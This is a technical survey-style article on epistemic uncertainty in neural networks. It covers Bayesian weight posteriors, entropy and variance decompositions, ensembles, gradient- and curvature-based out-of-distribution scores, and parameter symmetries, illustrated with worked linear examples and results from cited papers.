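# Epistemic uncertainty in neural networks: parameter certainty, robust predictions and unfamiliar inputs

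## What it means for a neural network to be uncertain

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model of the data is right. Researchers usually contrast it with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves. The distinction matters most when a neural network receives an input that its training did not cover. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an ordinary food classifier, which will assign a selfie to one of its dishes. A user would like the probability attached to that answer to give some warning. Many people expect a properly built network to be sure on inputs like its training data and unsure on others. A common explanation for why this should happen involves the network's parameters.

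### Parameters and probabilities

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It may have millions or billions of them. The network passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs a few numbers. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to lower a loss, a score that is high when the network gives low probability to the correct answers in the training set.

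In classification, the network's last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. With two classes, a gap of about 2.2 between the scores gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In regression, where the answer is a quantity such as a temperature, the network may output a mean and a variance instead.

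A softmax probability of 0.9 expresses confidence only under one particular setting of the weights, and it does not show whether that setting is wrong for the input. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) observe that the top softmax output of a convolutional network, a standard design for images, is typically much larger than the real probability of that class. They attribute this overconfidence to using one model and ignoring the others consistent with the data.

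### The networks that training leaves out

Two data points are enough to show how many different functions can fit the same data. One straight line passes through a point at x = 0 and a point at x = 1. Adding the term c·x(x − 1) to that line gives a curve that still fits the data perfectly for every value of c, because the term is zero at both points. The term shifts the prediction by only −c/4 halfway between the points, but by 6c at x = 3. Someone who fits one such curve and checks only its fit will not learn that every other value of c fits equally well.

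Neural networks are in a similar position on a much larger scale, because practitioners often fit millions of parameters to thousands of examples, as Wilson and Izmailov point out. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) describes large valleys of low loss in the space of weights. Networks from different places in a valley all perform well but make meaningfully different predictions on test data. Training returns one of these networks, and which one depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

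Bayesian inference keeps the whole collection. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w before anyone has looked at the data D, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the training data under the weights w. The posterior, p(w | D), is the distribution over weights after seeing the data. A common prior is a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight. Many practitioners use it without thinking of it as a prior, because adding a penalty of λ times the squared size of the weights to the loss is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2λ). *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) uses this correspondence. Ordinary training with this penalty looks for the weights where the posterior is highest and ignores the rest of the distribution.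 In the two-point example, the data don't constrain c, so if the prior treats c as independent of the line, the posterior for c is the same as its prior.

To predict the answer y for a new input x, the Bayesian recipe averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

This average, called the predictive distribution, is an integral that nobody can compute exactly for a network of realistic size. In practice, people approximate it by running the input through the network with a few different weight settings and averaging the outputs.

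### Two sources of uncertainty, and how to separate them

An averaged prediction of fifty-fifty can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every plausible network puts the chance at 0.5 because the photograph is hopelessly blurred or the outcome is a fair coin toss. It would remain even for someone who knew the right model. If half of the plausible networks instead give an answer a probability near 1 and the other half give it a probability near 0, the uncertainty is epistemic, and on the usual account more data will remove it.

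The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives an example of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Measuring a table with a ruler involves aleatoric uncertainty, because the next reading will be noisy however many have already been taken. A classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat has epistemic uncertainty, because it fails on many cats but improves with more pictures of them. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this split a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either kind depending on the choice of model and features. The exact definition of epistemic uncertainty is also in dispute.

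The standard way to put numbers on the two parts uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p · ln p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one answer has probability 1, and for two equally likely answers it is ln 2, about 0.693 nats. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the entropy of the predictive distribution as follows:

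total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + mutual information

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty because it is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the model is fixed. The mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. It equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy, and it is zero exactly when all the models give the same probabilities.

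The table illustrates this with two equally plausible models and a yes-or-no question. It gives each model's probability for "yes" and the resulting quantities in nats.

| Model A | Model B | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

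The top two rows have the same averaged prediction and the same total entropy, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is like a bent coin that lands on one side nine times in ten, when nobody knows which side. The pair of 0.5s is like a fair coin. If one toss of the bent coin gives a "yes", Bayes' rule moves the odds between the models from even to nine to one, and the entropy over which model is right falls from 0.693 to 0.325. A "no" favours the other model and lowers the entropy by the same 0.368 nats. This equals the mutual information, which is the expected drop in entropy from one toss. An observer learns nothing about which model is right from tossing the fair coin, because the two models are the same. Depeweg and colleagues use mutual information for active learning, the practice of choosing which examples to label next, where the best choice is the example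 with the highest mutual information.

In the bottom row of the table, both models give "yes" a probability of 0.9, the total entropy is low and the mutual information is zero. Yet the true answer may well be "no", and both models may be badly wrong about its probability. All the quantities in the table are calculated from the models' outputs, so they measure how far the models agree with one another. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if there is an independent reason to think that plausible models would not share the same mistake.

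For regression the usual tool is variance, which the law of total variance splits in the same manner:

Var(y) = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

If one network predicts 18 degrees and another 22, each with a variance of 1, the average variance is 1, the variance of the two means around 20 is 4, and the total is 5. The formula also works for the yes-or-no case if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 then have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic.

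### Ways of finding the plausible networks

Both decompositions need a set of plausible models, and there are several ways to get one.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weight settings from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle across the loss surface. Its samples are exact given unlimited time, but it takes so much computation that researchers use it mainly as a reference for faster methods.

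The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and places a Gaussian around its weights, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it rises steeply. Practical versions often apply this only to the last layer.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate uncertainty.

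A deep ensemble is a group of networks, commonly five, that share a design and a training set but start from different random weights. The networks are trained separately, and the spread of their predictions serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Gaussian processes have no weights. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs covary. For regression, the calculation is exact. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that subtracting the noise variance from the predictive variance leaves a remainder that can count as epistemic, and that the kernel largely determines this remainder. Gaussian processes come up often in work on neural networks because certain Bayesian neural networks converge to them as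 the number of hidden units goes to infinity.

Any estimate of this kind can miss its target, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves as much for ensembles.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The support of the training distribution is the region of inputs it can produce. An OOD input can still lie inside the support, for instance when a kind of picture that was rare in training becomes common in use.

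Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. Covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves their labels valid, while semantic shift introduces classes that the model has never seen. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each for a street camera. Nightfall is a covariate shift because a car is still a car in the dark, although the network may recognise it less reliably. The first bicycle is a semantic shift if training included no bicycles. These shifts call for different responses. Ideally, the network would still classify the car correctly at night, but none of its labels fits the bicycle, so the best it can do is decline to classify it.

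Researchers who test whether an uncertainty score picks out out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs usually report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve comes from sliding a threshold along the score and recording, at each position, how many inputs of each kind fall on the correct side. The area under it is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. If two OOD inputs score 0.37 and 0.10 and two in-distribution inputs score 0.20 and 0.05, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so it can be 1 even if the scores are meaningless as probabilities.

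### Two claims inside one intuition

The intuition about sure and unsure networks can now take a more exact form. Training data pin down the parameters, so plausible versions of the network agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. That sentence runs together two claims:

1. If the parameters are well determined, predictions are stable.
2. On inputs unlike the training data, plausible models disagree.

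These claims are separate, and in some cases they conflict. Suppose the model is a straight line, y = a + bx. Enough data between x = 0 and x = 1 will determine a and b to any desired precision. The predictions are then stable, which fits claim 1, but they are just as stable at x = 1,000, where they should disagree if claim 2 is right. If we restore the free term c·x(x − 1) and have data only at x = 0 and x = 1, claim 2 holds, because the term is zero at both points and the data don't constrain c.

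Both claims have serious support, and both are disputed. For claim 1, Gillis and Trappenberg give the standard account: a posterior with substantial uncertainty about the parameters produces a wide predictive distribution, and with infinite data the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. Wilson and Izmailov more cautiously hold that a single network can stand in for the whole posterior if the posterior has a sharp peak and predictions hardly vary across the weights that remain plausible. A sharp peak alone may not be enough, since a tiny change in a weight can cause a large change in an output. Rügamer argues that the weights can stay undetermined forever even when every prediction is fixed, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function.

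Some direct evidence from small problems supports claim 2. Wilson and Izmailov fitted a one-dimensional regression to clusters of data with gaps between them, and used 200 runs of HMC to get close to the true predictive distribution. This distribution widened in the gaps, and an ensemble of 50 networks gave a similar one. An approximation that needed less computation, but explored only the neighbourhood of one solution, was extremely overconfident in the gaps. Depeweg and colleagues drew 750 points that were dense in three places and sparse in between, and found that mutual information was high where data were scarce.

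The same authors also report a case that fits less well. In a toy control problem called wet-chicken, data were scarcest in one corner of the map, but mutual information peaked in another, where the motion was harder to learn, so scarcity was evidently not the only factor. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), where they single out a 2017 statement as misleading. It said that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the data.

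*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines ensembles of networks that work on graphs, such as maps of linked road sensors. After training, the members of an ensemble had different weights but computed nearly the same function. On classification tasks, the epistemic part of their entropy rarely exceeded 0.1 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Under covariate shift, the members made larger errors, but their predictions still agreed.

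## The parameter view: well-determined weights give stable predictions

The graph networks that agreed on wrong answers are a reason for caution about ensembles, but they don't settle whether uncertainty about the weights is the right thing to measure. The case for measuring it is clearest in linear models, where the posterior is exact and we can trace the uncertainty by hand from the data to the weights to a prediction.

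### A line through the origin

Suppose y = wx plus noise, with a single unknown weight w. The prior for w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The precision of w, which is one divided by its variance, is 1 under the prior, and each training point adds x² to it. Ninety-nine points at x = 1 or x = −1 therefore raise the precision to 100, so w has variance 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1.

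The prediction at a new input x is wx, so its standard deviation is 0.1 times the size of x, or 0.1 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 50. With 9,999 training points, the precision of w is 10,000, and these standard deviations fall to 0.01 and 0.5. All four figures leave out the noise in the next observation, which adds a variance of 1 at every input. The uncertainty grows with distance from the origin without a separate rule for distance, because any error in the slope is multiplied by x.

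The standard deviation is zero at x = 0, even though the training set has no points there either, because every line through the origin predicts zero there. The uncertainty at an input depends on how much the plausible lines differ there, and the location of the training data matters only because it affects which lines are plausible.

### Two inputs that were always equal

An input can also be unfamiliar without being far from the training data. For example, a model might predict house prices as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. If every house in the training set has equal numbers of each, the training data determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all predict 2 for the input (1, 1), but they predict 2, 1 and 0 for the input (1, 0), a house with one bedroom and no bathroom.

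Give both weights independent standard normal priors, and let the training set consist of n examples at (1, 1) with noise variance 1. The posterior variance of the sum w₁ + w₂ is then 2/(1 + 2n), which shrinks towards zero. The variance of the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at 2, its prior value, however large n becomes. The prediction at (1, 0) is w₁, which is half the sum plus half the difference, so its variance is

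1/2 + 1/(2(1 + 2n))

and never falls below one half. The table gives the variance of the prediction at three inputs.

| Training examples | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, 0) | Input (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.502 | 24.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.25 |

After 10,000 examples, the prediction at (50, 50), far outside the training data, has half the variance of the prediction at (1, 0), which is close to the training examples. A measure based only on distance from the training data would rank (50, 50) as more uncertain. The calculation also helps identify which data to collect. A single example at (1, 0) would reduce the variance there from 0.50 to 0.33, but no number of further examples at (1, 1) could do so.

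Neither weight is well determined on its own, since each keeps a variance of about one half. Only their sum is nearly certain, because an error in one comes with an opposite error in the other. So "well-determined weights" must mean that the combinations of weights a prediction uses are well determined.

### From lines to networks

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but close to a trained solution w* it is approximately so:

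f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

Here J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights: a list, with one entry per weight, of how fast the output changes when that weight changes. If Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights, which records their variances and how their errors go together, then

variance of the prediction at x ≈ J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

For the line through the origin, J(x) = x and Σ = 0.01, so the variance of the prediction at x = 50 is 50² × 0.01 = 25, and the standard deviation is 5.

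The two-input example carries over to networks. For regression with a Gaussian prior, the inverse of the covariance is the prior precision plus one contribution from each training example, and each example adds precision only along its own gradient. In linearised models, the posterior therefore keeps the variance of the prior along any direction in weight space that changes no training prediction, as Miani (2026) proves in the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*. There are usually many such directions. If a network has one output, a million weights and 50,000 training examples, the examples can constrain at most 50,000 directions, so at least 950,000 keep their prior variance.

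An unfamiliar input can make a prediction depend on these unconstrained directions. For example, a network might have a hidden unit that responds to spokes, even though none of its training photographs contain any. The unit outputs zero on every training image, so its outgoing weight never affects the loss, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. A photograph of a bicycle activates the unit, and the prediction then depends on a weight that the training data did not constrain. Networks that were indistinguishable in training will therefore disagree about the bicycle. In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), these directions appear as the flat directions of the training loss.

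The argument has a gap. In the two-input example, a new familiar input such as (3, 3) is a multiple of (1, 1), so its prediction depends only on the well-determined sum. But part of the gradient of a new photograph from the training distribution will lie outside the 50,000 constrained directions, and if that part is large, the prediction will be uncertain even though the photograph is familiar. So the parameter view also requires that the gradients of familiar inputs resemble those of the training examples more than the gradients of unfamiliar inputs do. No theorem about posteriors establishes this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

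The linear approximation has limits. The Σ in the formula usually comes from the Laplace approximation, which *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls a pragmatic estimate around one trained solution, not a faithful description of all plausible weights. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) also distinguishes between using the sampled weights in the linearised network and using them in the original one, and the results can differ. Suppose a network with output w₁w₂x has been trained to w₁ = w₂ = 1, which fits the point x = 1, y = 1. Raising one weight by t and lowering the other by t leaves the linearised output at 1 for any t, but the true output is 1 − t², which falls to zero at t = 1. Weights sampled from the Gaussian can therefore fit the data in the linearised network but not in the original. Miani reports that the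 original Laplace approximation is known for severe underfitting of this sort, and that the linearised version avoids it by using the same approximation throughout.

A network can output its own variance directly, without a distribution over its weights, but that variance can be unreliable far from the training data. Miani's thesis illustrates this with a network that turns points in a plane into images of handwritten digits. One version had an output for its own variance. It was well calibrated on the training points, but it was most confident in a corner of the plane far from all of them. The other version had a Gaussian distribution over its weights, and its variance came from the spread of the resulting images. That variance behaved sensibly away from the data as well. This example uses one small network, but the failure has a general cause. When the input is far from the data, the variance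 output extrapolates as arbitrarily as the network's other outputs.

### Methods built on gradients and curvature

The covariance Σ has an entry for every pair of weights, so a million weights give it a trillion entries. Practical methods differ mainly in how much of Σ they discard. Linearised methods have the advantage, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, of giving their answer in closed form from a single pass through the network, without sampling weights.

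Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, keep only the distinction between constrained and unconstrained directions. Their method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It removes the directions of highest curvature from the gradient J(x) and takes the length of what remains as the score. They prove that, in the linear approximation, this score is proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions across random weight changes that leave the training loss nearly unchanged. On four small tabular datasets, they compared the score with the spread of predictions across twenty separately trained networks and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.87. The weights near one solution therefore carry some information about what other training runs would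 have produced.

In the same paper, Madras and colleagues tested the two-input case directly. They gave the four datasets new columns that were exact combinations of two existing columns, trained networks, and then broke the link in some test examples by drawing the new columns independently. The values in these examples were still ordinary individually and were new only in combination. Their score identified the broken examples better than three measures of distance to the nearest familiar input, two of which measured distance inside the network.

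The results on photographs were much more mixed. Madras and colleagues trained a network to recognise men, using celebrity photographs selected so that every man wore glasses and no woman did. Its error rate was 3 per cent on new faces that followed this pattern and 98 per cent on faces that broke it. The version of the score based on the gradient of the prediction detected the pattern-breaking faces with an AUROC of 0.36, worse than guessing. A version based on the gradient of the loss reached 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the plain softmax probability. When the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, neither version got above 0.58. The 98 per cent error rate suggests that training reliably led to a network that used glasses, since the rate would have been nearer to half if glasses and facial features had been equally likely. This may explain the poor detection,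 because a search close to such a solution may not find one that uses facial features.

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, retain more of Σ. They use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's output distribution changes when the weights change slightly. Averaged over the training set, it shows which directions the data constrain, and it gives them an approximate Σ. The score for a new input is the expected change in the output distribution when the weights vary according to that posterior:

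score(x) = Tr(F(x) Σ)

F(x) is the Fisher matrix at the new input, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For regression with one output and fixed noise, this is J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ again, up to a constant factor. To avoid storing the full matrix, Sharma and colleagues multiply it by random matrices during one pass over the data and recover its leading directions from the much smaller result. Dropping the other directions can only make the score too high, which is safer than making it too low.

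Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three regression and three classification problems. In one, they trained the network on red wines and used white wines as the unfamiliar inputs. In another, they trained it on runway images from clear mornings and tested it on images from other hours and other weather. The score often matched or beat an ensemble of five networks while using only one. It did worst on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where the version that used all the layers did worse than the entropy of the softmax output. Restricting the analysis to the last layers helped. Sharma and colleagues suspect that early layers compute generic features that suit almost any natural image, so gradients there are a poor guide to whether an input is familiar. If they are right, the gradient similarity that the parameter view relies on holds better in some layers than in others.

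Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, use neither Σ nor the training data. Their score uses only the size of the gradients, on the idea that an unfamiliar input would require larger adjustments to the weights. They compute a gradient for the log-probability of each class, weight the classes by the square roots of their probabilities, give more weight to deeper layers, and average the gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the input. They justify the score with a theorem about unlimited data, in which the posterior shrinks to a narrow Gaussian that they assume is equally wide in every direction. Wang and Ji concede that the assumptions are hard to meet. Their error bound requires far more examples than the square of the number of weights, so a network with a million weights would need far more than a trillion examples.

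The main problem is the equal-width assumption, which erases the difference between constrained and unconstrained directions. In the two-input model the gradient is the input itself, so its squared length is larger at the familiar input (1, 1), where it is 2, than at the unfamiliar input (1, 0), where it is 1. Noise causes a similar problem. In a two-class model with a single layer of weights, the average gradient length, weighted by the class probabilities, is 2p(1 − p) times the length of the input, which is largest at p = 0.5. A fair coin therefore gets a high score even after the network has been trained on a million flips, when there is nothing left to learn about it. In the full formula, Σ would have shrunk and lowered the score.

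Still, the method did well in experiments. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with street-view house numbers as the unfamiliar images, its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for softmax entropy. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 0.88, compared with 0.53 for entropy and 0.80 for a Laplace approximation that, unlike this method, used the training data. When Wang and Ji used the scores to choose which images to label next, average accuracy over four datasets was 48.8 per cent, compared with 46.0 for entropy. But the method was barely better than entropy at ranking a network's own errors, scoring 0.904 against 0.902 on their scale. An older score, which measures the gradient towards a uniform answer, had an AUROC of only 0.11 on the house numbers, which means it usually rated familiar images as more uncertain than unfamiliar ones. The usefulness of a gradient's size evidently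 depends on which gradient is measured, and some of the method's success probably comes from the softmax probabilities in its score.

Resampling is another way to avoid a Bayesian prior. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, ask how much a prediction would change if the training set had been different. They extend the standard result for linear regression to neural networks by linearising them, and justify this with earlier experiments in which training behaved almost linearly after a short initial phase. One of their estimators responds to sparse training data and another to noisy labels. On Californian house prices, the estimators show which of these problems makes predictions for a district uncertain, which helps in deciding whether to collect data on more houses or improve the existing records.

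However, this variance is zero in directions the data don't cover. In the two-input model, the usual penalty on large weights leads to w₁ = w₂ regardless of the noise in the training set, so retraining gives nearly the same prediction at (1, 0) every time, even though the choice of equal weights is arbitrary. The Bayesian floor of one half exists only because the prior assigns probability to unequal weights.

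The next table shows several of these scores for the two-input model after 100 examples. The row for separate variances uses the Gaussian without correlations that is best by the standard variational criterion. This common simplification saves memory by storing only one variance per weight.

| Score | Familiar (1, 1) | Unfamiliar (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior variance | 0.010 | 0.502 |
| Madras and colleagues, squared score | 0 | 0.5 |
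| Separate variance for each weight | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Squared gradient length alone | 2 | 1 |
| Nodet and George, variance under resampled noise | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Only the top two rows rank the inputs correctly. The other three leave out either the correlation between the weights or the prior's width in the unseen direction, and they make the familiar input look less certain than the unfamiliar one.

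*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) applies the idea to the features inside a network instead of the weights. It inserts a small module between two layers of a trained network and trains the module to change the features as much as possible without changing the final output. The module learns which feature changes have little effect on the output for familiar inputs. On an unfamiliar input, these changes may affect the output, and *CUPID* uses the shift in the output as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. To a first approximation, this shift is the sensitivity of the output to the features multiplied by the size of the feature change.

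Xu and Fan tested the module on a network that detects glaucoma in photographs of the eye. The module distinguished the training collection from two other glaucoma collections with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.73 and 0.87 for Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures look nothing like eyes, its AUROC was 0.90. The module's separate estimate of aleatoric uncertainty did better on CIFAR-10, at 0.98, but scored only 0.38 on the first glaucoma collection. Xu and Fan also retrained the module without the instruction to make large changes. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.84 on the first glaucoma collection and hardly changed on the second, so the search for ignored changes explains only a small part of the performance.

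### What "robust" can mean

If J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ is small, the prediction at x is robust in the sense that replacing the trained weights with other plausible ones would barely change it. Engineers usually use "robust" to mean that a network stays accurate when its inputs shift naturally, as when night falls on a street camera, or that nobody can change its answer by tampering slightly with the input. Neither of these properties follows from robustness to changes in the weights.

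Natural shift changes the inputs but not the weights, so accuracy depends on whether the learned function is right for the new inputs. Suppose the true relation is y = x³ and someone fits a line through the origin to 9,999 points at x = 1 and x = −1. The line y = x matches the cube at both, so the fit looks perfect. At x = 50, the model predicts about 50 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the true value is 125,000. No line through the origin is right at both 1 and 50. A large variance, as at (1, 0), is a useful warning, but it doesn't make the prediction more accurate, and averaging over the free weights can even make it worse.

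Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the output. Their effect depends on the gradient with respect to the input, which can be large even when every weight is known exactly. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs and known weights of 0.1 or −0.1, so Σ is zero and every prediction has zero variance due to the weights. If, before alteration, each input is 1 or −1 at random, the output has a standard deviation of 10 across examples. An adversary who moves each input by only 0.01 in the direction that raises the output raises it by 10. The variance due to the weights is still zero, so it doesn't reveal the change.

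According to a proposition by Wang and Ji, under certain conditions, every small change to the weights has a counterpart change to the input with the same effect on the output. They use this to justify randomly perturbing inputs instead of weights. It doesn't show that well-determined weights protect against adversarial inputs, because their score averages over random perturbations, while an adversary looks for the worst one. In the linear model, random changes of 0.01 to each input typically move the output by 0.1, a hundred times less than an adversary's changes of the same size.

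## When certain weights and certain predictions come apart

According to Claim 1, well-determined parameters give stable predictions. Weights can also stay uncertain forever while every prediction becomes stable, and they can become completely certain at values that give badly wrong predictions.

### Freedom that no input can reveal

If a model has the form f(x) = a·b·x and the true slope is 2, unlimited data determine the product ab but neither factor, so the pairs (a, b) = (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) all remain plausible. All three define the same function, predicting 6 at x = 3 and 2,000 at x = 1,000, so no future input can separate them. In the linearised variance formula, the gradient (bx, ax) is perpendicular to the direction (a, −b), in which the product stays constant, so uncertainty in that direction adds nothing to the variance at any x.

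The weights for bedrooms and bathrooms have a different kind of freedom, because a house without a bathroom tells the equally good settings apart.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a more consequential case from epidemiology. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. The model predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5 per cent in the second. In their own simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast peaks differed by orders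 of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started.

A large variance in a weight matters only if the plausible settings of the weights compute different functions that agree on the training data.

### Symmetries in a network's weights

Rügamer works out the harmless case in detail for networks with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ vₘ · max(0, uₘ · x)

Each hidden unit m has a list of incoming weights uₘ and one outgoing weight vₘ. ReLU, the function max(0, ·), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

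Reordering the units changes the weights but not the sum. Five units have 120 orderings and ten have more than 3.6 million. If the outgoing weights of two units are 1 and −1, the weight in the first position is 1 in one ordering and −1 in the other. Its variance across the two orderings is 1, and no amount of data reduces it. This variance reflects how much the units differ from each other, not uncertainty about the function. Deep ensembles can show the same variance, since separately trained networks may learn the same function with their units in different orders.

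Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number also leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. The pairs with ab = 2 are the simplest example. Among them, the usual penalty on large weights favours (√2, √2) and (−√2, −√2), which minimise a² + b². Rügamer concludes that, if the network has exactly as many units as the true function needs, the posterior shrinks to the best setting and its reorderings. That looks too strong for a prior of fixed width. All pairs with ab = 2 have the same likelihood, so with standard normal priors the posterior density at (1, 2) is 61 per cent of the density at (√2, √2), however much data there is. If so, the weights would be even more uncertain than Rügamer supposes, though his experiments show little sign of the extra spread.

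His main results concern networks with more units than necessary. In these networks, two scaled copies of a unit can together produce its original output. If one copy has all its weights multiplied by √c and the other by √(1 − c), they contribute shares c and 1 − c of that output, so the sum is the same for any c between 0 and 1. The squared weights also add up to the original total, so the penalty is the same for every c. Unlike reordering units, which produces separate points in weight space, splitting them produces continuous surfaces of equally good settings.

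With a Gaussian prior, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2 for p inputs. With five inputs and two copies, each share has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19 in the limit of unlimited data. The classical theorem that posteriors narrow in proportion to 1/√n does not apply, because it assumes that every small change to the weights affects the predictions. Changing c does not affect the predictions, so the data carry no information about c. Rügamer's Proposition 1 covers all such cases. If the posterior concentrates on the weight settings of a single function, the variance of the prediction at any fixed input goes to zero, even if the covariance of the weights stays positive or grows without limit.

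He tested this on artificial data from a network with five inputs and five hidden units. The training sets ranged from 64 to 16,384 examples, and the fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 hidden units. In networks with five units, the predictions converged to the true function as the data grew. The total variance of the weights stayed constant, but the variance within any single ordering of the units vanished. In the wider networks, the shares matched the predicted distribution for groups of 2 to 14 copies. The extra freedom had no lasting benefit for prediction. With 64 examples and five units, averaging over posterior samples gave an error of 0.220, and ordinary training gave 0.281. With 2,048 examples and 20 or 40 units, both methods had an error of 0.204.

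These results don't show that real networks agree on unfamiliar inputs. A network of the assumed form generated the data, and the inputs came from a Gaussian distribution, which can produce any point, so the data included inputs that switch each hidden unit on and inputs that switch it off. The earlier unit that responds to spokes never switched on in training, so its weights were left free, and networks that fit the training data equally well can disagree on a new input that switches it on. Rügamer's exact results also cover only networks with one hidden layer. He expects reordering and splitting to occur inside deeper networks too, but those have further redundancies that his theory does not describe.

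Weights and predictions can even move in opposite directions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, studied graph networks that predict properties of molecules, using a Bayesian treatment of the last layer only. When they increased the training data from 1 to 20 per cent of the available set, the average standard deviation of the last-layer weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but predictive uncertainty fell. In such a layer, the variance of a prediction is approximately

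Σ zᵢ² σᵢ²

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its weight. Suppose there are two features, both with the value 1, and both weights have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance is 0.005. If the values become 1 and 0 and the standard deviations become 0.02 and 0.20, the average standard deviation rises to 0.11, but the variance falls to 0.0004.

Choi and colleagues found this kind of shift towards features with well-determined weights, and penalties designed to disrupt it increased predictive uncertainty. Their approximate posterior ignores correlations between weights and pulls the standard deviations of unused weights towards the prior's value of 1, so some of this increase may come from the approximation.

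### Should the spread of the weights count?

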